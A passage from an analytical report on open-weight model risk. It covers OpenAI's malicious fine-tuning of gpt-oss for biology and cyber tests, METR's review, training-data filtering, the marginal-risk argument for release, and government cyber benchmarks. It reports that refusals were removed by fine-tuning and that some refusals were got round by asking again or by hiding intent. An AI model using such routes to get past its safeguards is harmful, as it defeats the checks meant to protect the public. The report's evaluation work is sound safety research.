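However, the comparison was unequal because OpenAI gave the other open-weight models neither a browser nor any malicious fine-tuning on these tests. Their scores therefore understate what an attacker could get from them. With equal treatment, they would probably have come closer to gpt-oss or passed it, which strengthens the claim about marginal risk. But the absolute risk is more concerning, because the open-weight models already available in August 2025 were probably more capable than the table suggests.

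SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, provided four more tests. OpenAI tried to make the comparison fairer here by including Perplexity Deep Research, a search product that appears to combine R1 with a browser. Papernotes gives these scores:

| SecureBio test (scores in %) | Fully tuned gpt-oss | o3, refusals removed | R1 with browser (Perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36.4 | Not given | 44.8 |
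| Human pathogens | 53.6 | 49.0 | 50.6 |
| Molecular biology | 48.8 | 47.5 | 44.3 |
| World-class biology (rare expert knowledge) | 47.9 | 54.8 | 43.1 |

On these figures, the tuned model beat o3 on two of the three tests given to both. Wallace and colleagues say the two performed similarly on average, so the finding that gpt-oss stayed below o3 in biology depends on OpenAI's internal tests. SecureBio also tested the models manually and on longer tasks. According to OpenAI, SecureBio judged the tuned model less reliable than o3 and its answers shallower.

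Wallace and colleagues report that the tuned model scored about three to five points higher than R1 with a browser. That matches three rows of the table, but on virology R1 scored eight points higher. The virology score of gpt-oss also fell during tuning, from 42.2% with only the refusals removed to 36.4% at the end. With 101 questions, the drop could be due to chance. It could also mean that OpenAI chose training material that favoured other skills, in which case an attacker focused on viruses might have done better.

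### The cyber results

OpenAI tested hacking with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. It trained the cyber version on 264 of these challenges, from high-school level upwards, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. It also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where the model must carry out a multi-step attack.

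| Test | Fully tuned gpt-oss | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| College-level challenges | No score, because OpenAI trained the model on them | Best of the models tested |
| Professional challenges | 3 points below o3 | 3 points above tuned gpt-oss |
| Five cyber ranges, no hints | 0% | 0% |

On the professional challenges, the tuned model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI's accounts again differ, this time on the ranges. Wallace and colleagues write that every model scored zero unless it had hints, whereas OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved a range even with them. OpenAI had no human scores for comparison, but expected a security professional to solve every range and most of the challenges.

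Removing refusals couldn't improve the cyber results, because the original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's cyber tests. Meta later suspected that safety training had held gpt-oss back on Cybench, but it used a different setup, so the two companies could both be right. The browser also helped very little. The tuned model did not use it in 74% of attempts and found something helpful with it in only 4%.

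Most failures came from general problems with how the model worked. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, dropped promising approaches and guessed when it should have kept going. Wallace and colleagues argue that gpt-oss had already received a lot of training in this sort of work, so a little more practice at hacking was unlikely to change much.

An attacker can also simply try again. OpenAI scored a challenge by the chance that at least one of 12 attempts would succeed, and then estimated how this would grow with more attempts, using the formula

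pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

where k is the number of attempts, p the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α a measure of how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, each attempt is a fresh chance, and ten attempts with p = 0.1 give a 65% chance of at least one success. If α is 0.5, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes, the same ten attempts give only 28%.

Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to gpt-oss's scores and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They call the estimate naive, and it extrapolates far beyond the number of attempts they made. They think hundreds of attempts might be feasible for someone searching source code in private, but needing that many would probably deter an intruder who has to stay unnoticed on a live network.

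The cyber arm is a less convincing worst case than the biology arm. The training set was small and contained no real zero-days, and the model had only basic tools, though other researchers have raised scores with more elaborate ones. Z.ai later improved GLM-5.3's exploitation skill sharply through post-training, which also suggests that larger gains are possible. GLM is a different model and Z.ai probably put in much more work, so gpt-oss might not have improved as much. Still, Z.ai's gains suggest that a null result from 264 practice challenges is weak evidence about what a determined, well-funded group could do.

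### What it means to fall below o3

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so if the tuned gpt-oss is less capable than o3, it should be below High too. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such evidence, concluded that the tuned model was below High. This reasoning depends on the tests ranking the models in the right order and on OpenAI having been right about o3.

For cybersecurity, the second condition was fairly safe to assume. No model, including o3, could complete a cyber range unaided, and OpenAI considered all its released models well below the High threshold.

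In biology, o3 was much closer to the capability threshold. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviewed OpenAI's method, notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, so OpenAI's decision about o3 seems to have depended heavily on that test. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 11 points below o3 on ProtocolQA and about six points below it on TroubleshootingBench. These gaps are better evidence for OpenAI's conclusion than the near ties on other tests.

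OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and uses software on a person's behalf, on 17 July 2025, 19 days before it released gpt-oss. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues mention this as a reason to test gpt-oss carefully, but they don't report ChatGPT agent's biology scores alongside the others. Their paper therefore compares gpt-oss with a model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, but doesn't show how close gpt-oss came to the one it treated as High.

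A direct comparison of the tuned gpt-oss with ChatGPT agent would have been useful, although it would not have settled where the High threshold lies, because OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent was a precaution. If the two had scored close together, OpenAI would have had to explain why it could rule out High for gpt-oss but not for ChatGPT agent. A wide gap would have made its case for gpt-oss much stronger.

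Wallace and colleagues list further reasons why they may have underestimated the model. For example, they did not retrain it on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and many dangerous abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. The weights of gpt-oss will also stay the same, but better training methods, tools and data may later let attackers get more out of them than OpenAI could in 2025.

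### METR's review of the method

METR reviewed the plan before OpenAI ran the main experiment. It received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. It then met the researchers and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

OpenAI asked METR only for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, either to bring out more of gpt-oss's dangerous abilities or to add tests. METR did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or advise on whether to release it.

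METR's urgent recommendations had these results:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable scores | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance, and retested every model |
| Train on biology material closer to ProtocolQA | Added practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures |
| Show how scores change with more computing at test time | Published plots of this |
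| State what money, skill and data the attacker has | Described the attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported scores for a version without refusals |
| Give clear criteria for High, and justify them | Explained why ProtocolQA was useful, but did not publish the criteria |

METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. One of those it declined was to use a more elaborate setup in every test, because it expected little gain from rerunning everything.

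The review improved the study. The error in ProtocolQA had made models look better than they were on the test that probably mattered most for the High decision. Without the extra practice material, a critic could have blamed the low ProtocolQA scores on a lack of relevant training. OpenAI also consulted SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang as reviewers, and added TroubleshootingBench after reviewers asked for a test that models could not have seen in training.

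METR's main remaining doubt was about the threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology, but did not say what they were or how it had chosen or registered them. Outsiders can therefore check whether gpt-oss scored below o3, but not whether either model scored below OpenAI's threshold. METR would like developers to publish their thresholds, or at least to show them to outside reviewers before testing begins.

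METR's independence was also limited, because it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it removed a comparison between the draft and the final paper because OpenAI considers drafts confidential.

METR also points out that OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker exclude some routes to harm. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights, and a malicious user could then build on that model without paying for any of the work. OpenAI's study did not cover this case, which is one of the harder ones to plan for because nobody involved in the retraining would need to intend harm.

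### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the weights

To limit what gpt-oss could teach an attacker, OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested whether the halving had worked by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained without that reduction. After removing the refusals from both models, they found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as they would have expected without the reduction.

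A model can learn a fact from half the usual number of documents, so this result may be weak evidence about the effect of removing a subject altogether. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested removal more directly in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on the same amount of text, and varied only how much material about hazardous biology the text contained.

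The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a technical list. A small classifier then selected which of these to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The model trained on unfiltered data got about half of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. The filtered models did clearly worse. When the researchers hid the answer options, so that a model could not score by picking the most plausible one, the filtered models performed at chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

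The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of hazard-related scientific text, across 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training. In earlier studies, those safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with other safeguards, including circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing on hazardous subjects. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopaedia text, while the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge after the same training. This matters for published weights because most people who fine-tune a model have no interest in weapons and could break a fragile safeguard by accident.

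The attacker in this experiment had far fewer resources than the one OpenAI assumed. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of the 550 billion on which each model was originally trained. By a common rule of thumb for estimating training compute, a single modern data-centre chip could train a model of this size on 300 million tokens in less than a day. Deep Ignorance is therefore good evidence that filtering stops low-budget attempts to restore the knowledge, but it does not show what a group with millions of dollars could do.

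The larger weakness, which Tse and colleagues mention, is that the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied with the question, for instance by a search tool. Circuit breaking offered some protection against this, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining it with filtering. But none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. In OpenAI's study, a browser was one of the two things that most improved gpt-oss in biology, so this weakness could matter a lot in practice, though how much probably depends on whether the knowledge the model lacks is online.

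The models in Deep Ignorance were also small and weak by 2026 standards. A larger model learns more from each document, so it might learn more from the few hazardous passages a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which shares several authors with Deep Ignorance, treats this as an unsolved question. It also notes that developers rarely report how much data they filter, which makes it hard to work out why filtering succeeds in one model and fails in another.

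### Filtering in biological foundation models

Filtering has worked less well in some biological foundation models, which learn from data such as DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Wei and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning some of these models quickly restored knowledge that developers had kept out of the training data.

The breadth of the filter may explain part of the contrast. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, an overview of the field, concludes that filtering seems to last when it removes a whole area of science, and cites Wei and colleagues as evidence that filtering out a narrower topic does not last. This makes some sense for biological sequences, because related organisms share much of their genetic machinery. A model that has never seen one group of viruses may still learn a good deal about them from their relatives, and a little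 extra training could supply the rest.

A developer could respond by filtering more widely, as O'Brien and colleagues did, accepting that this would remove many harmless documents. Their models kept their general abilities, but a model built for biologists might be much less useful if its training data left out most of virology. The problem could be worse in cyber security, where defenders and attackers need largely the same knowledge of how software fails. Nobody has yet shown that a filter can remove what attackers need without also removing what defenders need.

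## Whether a small marginal risk justifies release

OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss partly on the ground that it was little more capable in biology than models anyone could already download. Meta made a similar case for Code World Model. The argument runs:

1. People can already download models of similar ability.
2. The new model adds little to what those models can do.
3. So releasing the new model will add little harm.

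Even if this is right, a developer who uses it to justify a release also has to assume that a small addition to the harm is acceptable, however large the total has become.

### Where the argument came from

A policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others urged people to judge open models against closed models or older technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this comparison into a procedure. An analyst identifies a threat, describes the existing risk and defences, gives evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties.

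They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that research could not yet show how much risk open models added, so it had not shown that the added risk was small. In their own preliminary analyses, they found that the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. They made the cyber finding in early 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

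Kapoor and colleagues also warned that their procedure was "not a complete framework for making release decisions". It does not weigh benefits against risks, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

The NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, adopted the marginal-risk approach in its July 2024 report on open-weight models. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and the risk from weights already public. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and GitHub were among those who had recommended a marginal-risk approach.

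In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) called for monitoring open-weight models without imposing mandatory restrictions. According to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the Benton Institute's summary of the report, the agency also wanted the government to track how far open models lag behind closed ones and to keep the option of adding restrictions later.

The NTIA did not think the existence of unsafe systems made it wise to release another. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the NTIA's report as calling marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" to quantify.

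A year later, Wallace and colleagues relied more on comparison with existing models for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because the company could do so little after publishing the weights. That reasoning is debatable, since a developer that can't undo a release also has more reason to worry about the total risk. They also considered absolute capability, and warned that a series of open-weight releases could reach the High or Critical level without any single release being a clear jump.

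### How small steps reach the line

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a 100-point hazard test, and experts agree that a model becomes dangerous at 55. Developers may release a model only if it scores no more than 5 points above the best existing open-weight model. Six releases follow, each scoring 3 points higher than the last.

| Release | Score | Gain over the best existing model | Marginal test | Distance from the danger line |
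|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 3 | Pass | 12 below |
| 2 | 46 | 3 | Pass | 9 below |
| 3 | 49 | 3 | Pass | 6 below |
| 4 | 52 | 3 | Pass | 3 below |
| 5 | 55 | 3 | Pass | On the line |
| 6 | 58 | 3 | Pass | 3 above |

The fifth release reaches the line even though every release followed the rule. Tightening the limit to 2 points would only delay this until the eighth release, if each release gains 2 points. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers can pass a marginal test by taking smaller steps. A company whose new model is 9 points better would fail the test, but it could publish two intermediate versions first and pass all three times.

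The post also argues that ten companies adding 1% each in a month would add 10% in total. That is true if each release builds on the last, but if all ten companies published equally capable models on the same day, the best available score would rise only once. The post acknowledges in a footnote that simple addition overstates the risk when several models could each cause the same disaster.

Noise in real tests makes the problem worse. Some of OpenAI's results for gpt-oss had confidence intervals several points wide. With such tests, a developer could honestly report that a 3-point gain was within the margin of error, and each of the next five developers could report the same about their own 3-point gain.

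*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* attributes the difficulty to a post-AI baseline, which includes existing models and so rises with every release. The fifth release in the table would show a gain of at least 15 points against a pre-AI baseline. The Frontier Model Forum calls the gradual escalation "risk creep", but notes that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

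A moving baseline doesn't have to produce this creep. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That rule allows no increase in risk, whereas the rule in the example allows 5 points every time.

### Replies and counter-replies

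After the fourth release, anyone can get a model that scores 52. A developer that withholds another model with the same score gives up the benefits of releasing it and may prevent very little harm, because the models already released remain available.

A commenter on the LessWrong post gave an extreme version of this point. Suppose three companies each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI, the first to succeed determines the outcome for everyone, and each company's system has only a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is 89.3%. With two companies it would be 86.4%, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points to a risk that was already very high.

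This reply is sound for capability that is already public. It doesn't cover the fifth release, because the existing models score 52 and withholding the new one would keep a model that scores 55 from becoming public. The developer may answer that a competitor will soon publish a similar model anyway, but that forecast needs its own evidence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

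The reply also depends on malicious users doing equally well with the existing models. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this: users must know about the alternative, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models. They consider the first two questionable and the last unlikely. They were writing about companies that relax safeguards because a competitor's are weaker, but the same conditions apply to publishing weights.

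A closed model is an even poorer substitute if its safeguards work. Tse and colleagues include proprietary models in the baseline for an open-weight release, which makes sense only to the extent that a malicious user can get the dangerous help from those models. Kapoor and colleagues say that analysts should examine how good the safeguards are instead of assuming that closed models are safe.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models spread decision-making power, support research and competition, and let outsiders inspect systems that affect them. These benefits could easily outweigh a small risk.

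But the benefits of a particular release are also marginal. If a model that scores 46 is nearly the same as one that scores 43, researchers who already have the older model may gain little from the new one. The new model could still be far cheaper, or better at languages that existing models handle badly, with almost no change in its hazard score. A developer that relies on such benefits should show what they are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, Centre for Future Generations, 2025) found few specific studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, and inferred likely benefits from research on open science and open-source software.

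**A developer can combine the marginal test with an absolute ceiling.** In the example, a rule that no release may reach 55 would stop the fifth. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering both marginal and absolute risk. The ceiling probably needs to be below the danger line. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise developers to leave a margin of safety because estimates are uncertain.

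Setting a ceiling seems the best of the replies, but it means accepting that a small marginal risk is not enough to justify a release. It also works only while every developer respects the ceiling, because each release becomes the baseline for the next. Once one company breaks the ceiling by publishing a model that scores 55, a second company can argue that releasing its own 55 adds no risk, and that withholding it would not remove the first model.

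Some safety frameworks allow for this, including OpenAI's, which has a clause on relaxing safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company adjust the recommended security for a model if publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security. An open-weight release could therefore also weaken the protection around a closed model. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind a lower score for letting marginal risk relative to competitors justify deployment.

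Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model met the "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur "without this particular model". On a literal reading, if two public models could each enable the same attack, neither would be critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the definition. They find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

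The baseline may also be poorly measured. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss rested on "a moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. RAND's review suggests that this is common. If a developer overestimates other models' capabilities, perhaps because their makers exaggerated them, it will underestimate the risk its own model adds.

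*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts the use of marginal risk with the practice in older safety-critical industries, which compare the risk that remains after safeguards with set criteria and a stable baseline. AI companies have not agreed on a baseline.

### Capability, capable users and expected harm

"This model adds little risk" can mean that it adds little capability, that it gives a dangerous capability to few additional people, or that it adds little expected harm. These claims need different evidence, and the first can be true even if the other two are false.

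A claim about capability concerns the most anyone can get a model to do. To support such a claim, a developer should compare the new model with the best existing open-weight models after giving them all the same tools and malicious fine-tuning. The tests must also be hard enough to reveal differences between the models. OpenAI did much of this for gpt-oss, although it fine-tuned only its own model.

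A claim about capable users concerns how many people could now do something dangerous that they couldn't do before. Suppose a new model exactly matches the best existing one on every hazard test but runs on one chip instead of eight. It would be no more capable on those tests, but many more people might be able to run it. A famous developer's name could also attract users who had never heard of the older model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk, and that models might also differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune, or in how often they hallucinate.

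Evidence for this claim would include running costs, download figures and trials in which people with different skills attempt the same task with the old model and the new one. The developer would also have to say which people it has in mind. Zhang's attacker profiles would help, because a model might help a chemistry student a great deal without adding anything for a trained virologist.

For expected harm, a small gain in capability can matter a great deal if it removes the main obstacle. Suppose an attack has four independent steps, and a novice using existing models succeeds at three of them 90% of the time and at the last only 10% of the time. The chance of completing the attack is

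0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 7%.

A new model raises the success rate on the last step from 10% to 20% and changes nothing else. The average score across the steps rises from 70% to 72.5%, which is a small enough increase to pass the 5-point test, but the chance of completing the attack doubles to about 15%. Conversely, a large gain in capability might add little harm if hardly anyone wants to use it for an attack, or if a later defence, such as a supplier's checks on orders, stops most attempts.

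The size of the possible damage matters too, so percentages can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* supports measuring the added risk for threats that exist without AI, but in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

To support a claim about expected harm, a developer would need a model of every step from release to damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to build one. Analysts first estimate the risk without language models, using historical rates, past incidents and expert judgement, and then estimate how much language models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to scenarios that each specify an attacker, a target and a method, such as ransomware against small businesses.

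These methods compare a world with AI to one without it. A release decision depends on how much risk one more model adds to the risk from existing models. That difference is much smaller and could easily be less than the uncertainty in the estimates. The problem is worse for a biological catastrophe, because there are so few past cases from which to calculate a rate.

An estimate of expected harm can also go out of date. *CENTRY* (2026), which defines AI risk as expected harm over a stated period, notes that a model's risk can change with the data, the computing power and the conditions of use. Tse and colleagues likewise say that a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm may follow. A developer's estimate that its model adds little harm could be accurate for the first month but wrong by the second year.

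## Independent tests of cyber capability

A developer that defends a release by arguing that it adds little risk beyond existing models has to know what those models can do. In cyber security, it no longer has to rely on other developers' reports, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, run the same tests on open-weight and closed models and publish the results. Irregular, a private security research company, does similar work.

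Cyber skill is easier to measure than skill in biology because a computer can check whether an attack on a test machine worked, and nobody has to handle anything dangerous.

### Narrow tasks and cyber ranges

A narrow task tests one skill. Examples include capture-the-flag challenges, like those OpenAI gave gpt-oss, and working out what a piece of software does without seeing its source code. Testers can run hundreds of these tasks automatically, so the scores are fairly precise.

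A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network and must find its own way through.

Long attacks punish unreliability. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of completing each step and can't continue after a failure. Its chance of completing all 32 steps is

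0.95^32 ≈ 19%.

With a 98% chance of success at each step, a model has a 52% chance of completing every step. Real models can retry a failed step, so this calculation underestimates their chances. But it shows how two models could score almost the same on narrow tasks and very differently on a cyber range.

Ranges have drawbacks as evidence. Runs are long, so testers usually make only about ten per model. A stalled run is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the skill for the next step or may have lost track of its plan.

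Results on both kinds of test also depend on how many tokens the model may use. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes an experiment in which Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million tokens per task to ten million. The length of task the model could complete half the time rose from 3.1 hours of expert work to 10.5 hours.

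### AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) was the institute's first public comparison of this kind. AISI chose DeepSeek V4-Pro (April) and GLM-5.2 (June), each of which might have led the open-weight field when it came out.

The narrow tasks covered skills such as finding software flaws, exploiting websites and breaking encryption. There were 70 tasks at four levels:

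- 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, such as data analysts
- 25 for apprentices with one to three years in the field
- 19 for practitioners with three to ten years
- 8 for experts with more than ten years

Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On "The Last Ones", each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

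| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models with similar results on narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Progress on "The Last Ones" | As far as Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a 100-million-token range run | $46 | $1.19 |
| Average cost of a task that both it and the closed model always solved | $6.12 (Opus 4.6: $15.17) | $0.28 (Opus 4.5: $12.50) |

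GLM-5.2 matched the two closed models at all four levels of difficulty. But the expert level had only eight tasks, so each one changes the score by 12.5 percentage points, and a modest gap could easily have gone undetected. AISI also ran its full suite of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task and found GLM-5.2 comparable to the same models, which makes the result more convincing.

On the cyber range, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. Still, the two results would be consistent if GLM-5.2 had the individual skills of a four-month-old closed model but was worse at combining them in sequence.

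A range run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, enough to pay for 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ. Cheap attempts are of little use to an attacker if the model gets stuck in the same place every time, but they matter much more once it succeeds occasionally.

Safeguards hardly got in the way. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI got around this by asking again.

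AISI found a lag of six to ten months when it tested open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the newer range of four to seven months suggests that the gap has narrowed. However, AISI did not publish details of the earlier tests, and the newer range is based on two models. AISI adds that its setup probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

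The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched also came out just before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 improved on their predecessors by some of the biggest margins AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 caught up with Opus 4.6 in four months, but this did not show that an open-weight model could catch up with Mythos Preview as quickly.

### CAISI's series

CAISI has published assessments of Chinese open-weight models since September 2025. In the first, it found that the best US model solved over 20% more cyber tasks than the best of the three DeepSeek models tested. CAISI's later findings on GLM-5.2 are close to those of its British counterpart, which eases a reasonable concern that the agency might favour American models. That concern arises because the announcement of the DeepSeek assessment quoted the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates".

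In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the model's scores alongside those of earlier models. Cybench is the set of hacking challenges that Meta used to test Code World Model. CVE-Bench uses known vulnerabilities in web applications.

| Model (scores in %) | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 66.7 | 46.9 |
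| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

DeepSeek's score on Cybench more than doubled between R1 in January 2025 and R1-0528 in May. The best open-weight model depends on the test, with Kimi K2 Thinking ahead on CVE-Bench and gpt-oss ahead on Cybench. The gap between open-weight and closed models also varies by test. gpt-oss scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on Cybench but 24 points lower on CVE-Bench.

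The gpt-oss score is also a good argument for outside testing. Meta reported that gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of 40 Cybench challenges, or 27.5%, even with ten attempts at each. CAISI recorded 49.5%, presumably for the same version of the model. The two used different setups, and the cause of the gap is unclear, but a reader with only Meta's figure would have thought the model much weaker.

For the 2026 models, CAISI moved to harder tests. CTF-Archive draws on 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can.

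ExploitBench gives partial credit, up to 16 points per vulnerability. Models earn points for steps ranging from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any program the attacker chooses. A model can therefore score 20% without completing a single attack.

The scores below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), except that Opus 4.6's comes from the earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

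| Model (scores in %) | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | Not given | 46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not given | 32 (estimated from a subset) |

CAISI (2026) combined the results of several tests and put GLM-5.2's cyber ability at about the level of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 also performed at about that level on AISI's narrow tasks. On CTF-Archive alone, it scored about seven points lower than Opus 4.6, but scores on this test have a standard error of nearly three points, so the gap could be partly chance. GLM-5.2 was clearly behind the best closed models of its time. Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench.

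CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, but that figure covers five subjects, including mathematics and natural science, so it does not measure the lag in cyber capability alone. The same evaluation found that DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about as capable as closed models two months old. The model did noticeably worse on CAISI's tests, which CAISI had committed to in advance and which included some that are not public.

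CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, as an attacker could. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the US models without their system-level safeguards, so it compared GLM-5.2 with what those models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

CAISI also sent GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them. It never refused to build exploits on ten ExploitBench tasks, where the requests showed no sign of criminal intent. A malicious user could presumably avoid refusals by leaving their intent out of the prompt, even without modifying the weights.

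### Kimi K3 and "The Last Ones"

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Before then, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested a hosted version. They could run only a few tests because of how the model was hosted, so the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is tentative about the model's overall ability.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution, a finished attack, on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

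Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, so a change of setup or a rerun can apparently move a score by about three points. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is larger than that. The ExploitBench scores for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 match those in The Decoder to the decimal. Z.ai probably took them from the institutes or a common source, in which case the card is not a second measurement.

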